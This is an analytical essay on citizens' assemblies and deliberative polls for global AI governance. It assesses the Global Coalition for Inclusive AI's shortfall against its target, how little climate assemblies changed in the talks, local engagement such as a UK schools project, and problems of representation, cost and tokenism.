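Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs public consultations, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives* describes the plan for 2025 and 2026. A series of local dialogues and one global deliberative poll would together engage 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries, with participants matching their country's population in age, gender and education. France, Switzerland, Britain and more than 80 civil society organisations and companies supported the coalition.

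The launch accounts, including Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*, describe one coalition event, an assembly of about 70 students during the Paris summit, which is 0.7 per cent of the target. In his spring 2026 submission, Davies still described the coalition as planning its poll. There is no sign of results since then, and the two-year cycle ends this month. Including the 503 people in India and the United States who joined the Stanford lab's November 2025 poll on AI agents would bring the total to under 6 per cent. That count is generous, because the lab ran the poll with six companies.

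The target of 10,000 people across 100 countries was ambitious, but it would provide only about 100 people per country. A result of 50 per cent among 100 randomly chosen people could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. In the 2023 poll on chatbots, 9.4 per cent of those surveyed eventually took part. To recruit 10,000 people at that rate, the coalition would have to survey about 106,000, many of them in countries where much of the population is offline.

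Citizen deliberation can be organized across many countries. An earlier Missions Publiques project, We, the Internet, brought together more than 5,500 citizens in 77 countries to discuss the future of the internet. The coalition's founders cite the quality of the recommendations as the project's main achievement, but they do not name a policy that changed because of those recommendations.

### The test from climate talks

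Supporters of the Citizens Track want to apply lessons from the UN climate conferences to AI governance. Organisers of those conferences have tried involving citizens directly, and these experiments are the best available test of whether negotiators use citizens' conclusions.

The first Global Assembly met online in late 2021. About 100 people chosen by lottery wrote a People's Declaration, which they presented at the Glasgow climate conference that November. The Glasgow Climate Pact, the main text that governments adopted there, does not mention it.

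In September 2024 a group of organisations launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York, with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) planned for it to start work on AI in early 2026. Both had a stake in the plan, since Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs Iswe, which was helping to set it up. But when members first met in January 2026, they discussed food and climate change.

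Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) explains how the organisers chose the 105 members. An algorithm picked points on a world map, weighted by regional population, with regions threatened by climate change slightly overrepresented. Local organisations found candidates near each point, and the organisers selected the members from them. The members met online for 14 three-hour sessions from 17 January to 14 March, in groups arranged by time zone and with support from local partners. They had to recommend what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share and eat food.

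The organisers developed this assembly with the Brazilian government, which hosted the COP30 climate conference in Belém. But COP30 ended in November 2025, about eight weeks before the first session, so its negotiators could not have used the recommendations. The next conference came eight months after the last session. Davies presents the assembly as a demonstration that citizens' deliberation can "dock into global decision making", but does not name a decision it affected.

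The assembly is good evidence that people with different languages and backgrounds can work through a complicated subject together for 42 hours, but it does little to support the white paper's larger claim that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". A few governments can hold up a decision in the talks on climate and on autonomous weapons, and an assembly of 105 citizens gives them little reason to change their minds.

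The scheduling problem is easier to solve. To influence the 2027 Dialogue, an assembly on AI would have to finish before the co-chairs settle the main topics, which may be months before delegates arrive. Shortly before COP30, Davies and Colom expected serious discussion there of the need for a permanent citizens' track in the climate talks. Such a track could help with scheduling because its organisers would not have to restart recruitment for each conference.

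Patel and Wilson also cite more than 200 climate assemblies worldwide, which they say have driven more ambitious action. Most were national or local. A city can build the bus lanes that its own transport assembly asks for, but a global assembly depends on governments that did not commission it and may disagree with one another.

### Engagement where people use AI

Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher, and Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext to promote citizens' assemblies, argue for building public engagement close to where AI is used instead of holding one global assembly. This makes sense for the many decisions about AI that schools, hospitals and cities make, because people there know how a system affects them and the official responsible can change it.

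The best example comes from Connected by Data's own work. In 2025 the British education ministry commissioned a project in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about generative AI. Over six weeks, more than 1,000 students gave their views, and many stressed that schools should protect the relationship between student and teacher. Davies reports that the project led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. His organisation is not a neutral judge of its own project, but his claim is plausible because the ministry that commissioned the project also wrote the standards.

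Local engagement can also include people whom international events miss. Davies warns against relying on digital participation and recommends working with community organisations that can reach people who are offline. Participants in the Geneva session on the Citizens Track wanted assemblies to adapt to local customs of discussion, timekeeping and recruitment, whereas a single global assembly has to choose one procedure for everyone.

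However, local bodies cannot decide everything. Patel and Wilson argue that power over AI lies at the global level and that national rules mostly respond to harm after it happens. A town can refuse face recognition in its streets but cannot make a frontier developer test a model before release. A resident of Nairobi or Lima who worries about loss of control over AI would have no local official able to act on that concern.

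The Citizens Track relies on community assemblies, and Davies also wants communities to take decisions, at the lowest possible level. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which also differ in recruitment and preparation. The remaining disagreement is about whether to spend scarce money on the link to global talks. The climate assemblies achieved little in such talks, so funding local engagement first looks like the safer choice, at least until an international forum promises to respond to citizens' conclusions.

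### One member for 78 million people

A global citizens' assembly of 105 people would have one member for about every 78 million people. If a lottery chose members purely by population, India would have about 19, while Barbados would have a member in roughly one of every 280 assemblies. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote. A global citizens' assembly would give much more weight to people in large countries, including poor ones that feel outvoted elsewhere, but small island states could lose the equal standing they have at the UN.

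Small groups also leave people out by chance. Suppose that a language community makes up 1 per cent of humanity, which is over 80 million people. The probability that none of the 105 members belongs to it is

0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.35

so the community would be absent from about one assembly in three. A member who did belong to it could not speak for the other 80 million either, since nobody elected them and nobody can vote them out.

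The lack of an electoral mandate would be a decisive objection if a citizens' assembly could bind governments, but none of the proposals gives it that power. Scientific advisers also lack an electoral mandate, as do diplomats from states without competitive elections. The members' range of experience and the evidence they heard are good reasons to consider the assembly's advice, but they do not justify announcing that "the world's citizens" support a policy.

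Cost is also a constraint, because each global assembly needs interpreters, moderators and partners in dozens of places. The fund for travel to the first Global Dialogue had only four donors, and a foundation that pays for an assembly may have less to spend on helping small delegations attend. Participants in the Geneva session suggested raising money locally, partly to protect independence. Companies could pay more, but Davies and Colom warn that corporate funding of citizens' input to the Dialogue risks "cooption".

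Governments may also use an assembly for show, quoting it when it agrees with them and ignoring it when it does not. People at the Geneva meetings already complained that nobody explains how outside contributions shape the results, and that international forums offer "symbolic inclusion" instead of real influence. The Geneva Graduate Institute, which helps run the Citizens Track, quotes its researcher Emrys Schoemaker as saying that the July meetings "left industry and citizens outside the room". Mosquera (2026), who took part from Ecuador, argues in *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes* that attending and speaking are not enough, because participation begins long before a meeting and has to continue afterwards.

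A forum could make it harder to use citizens' conclusions only symbolically by promising, before the citizens meet, to publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. Davies asks for a similar mechanism that tracks how public input shaped the discussions and reports back to the people who gave it. The Dialogue's new co-chairs could probably publish such a response in their own summary, though they could not commit any government to follow the advice.
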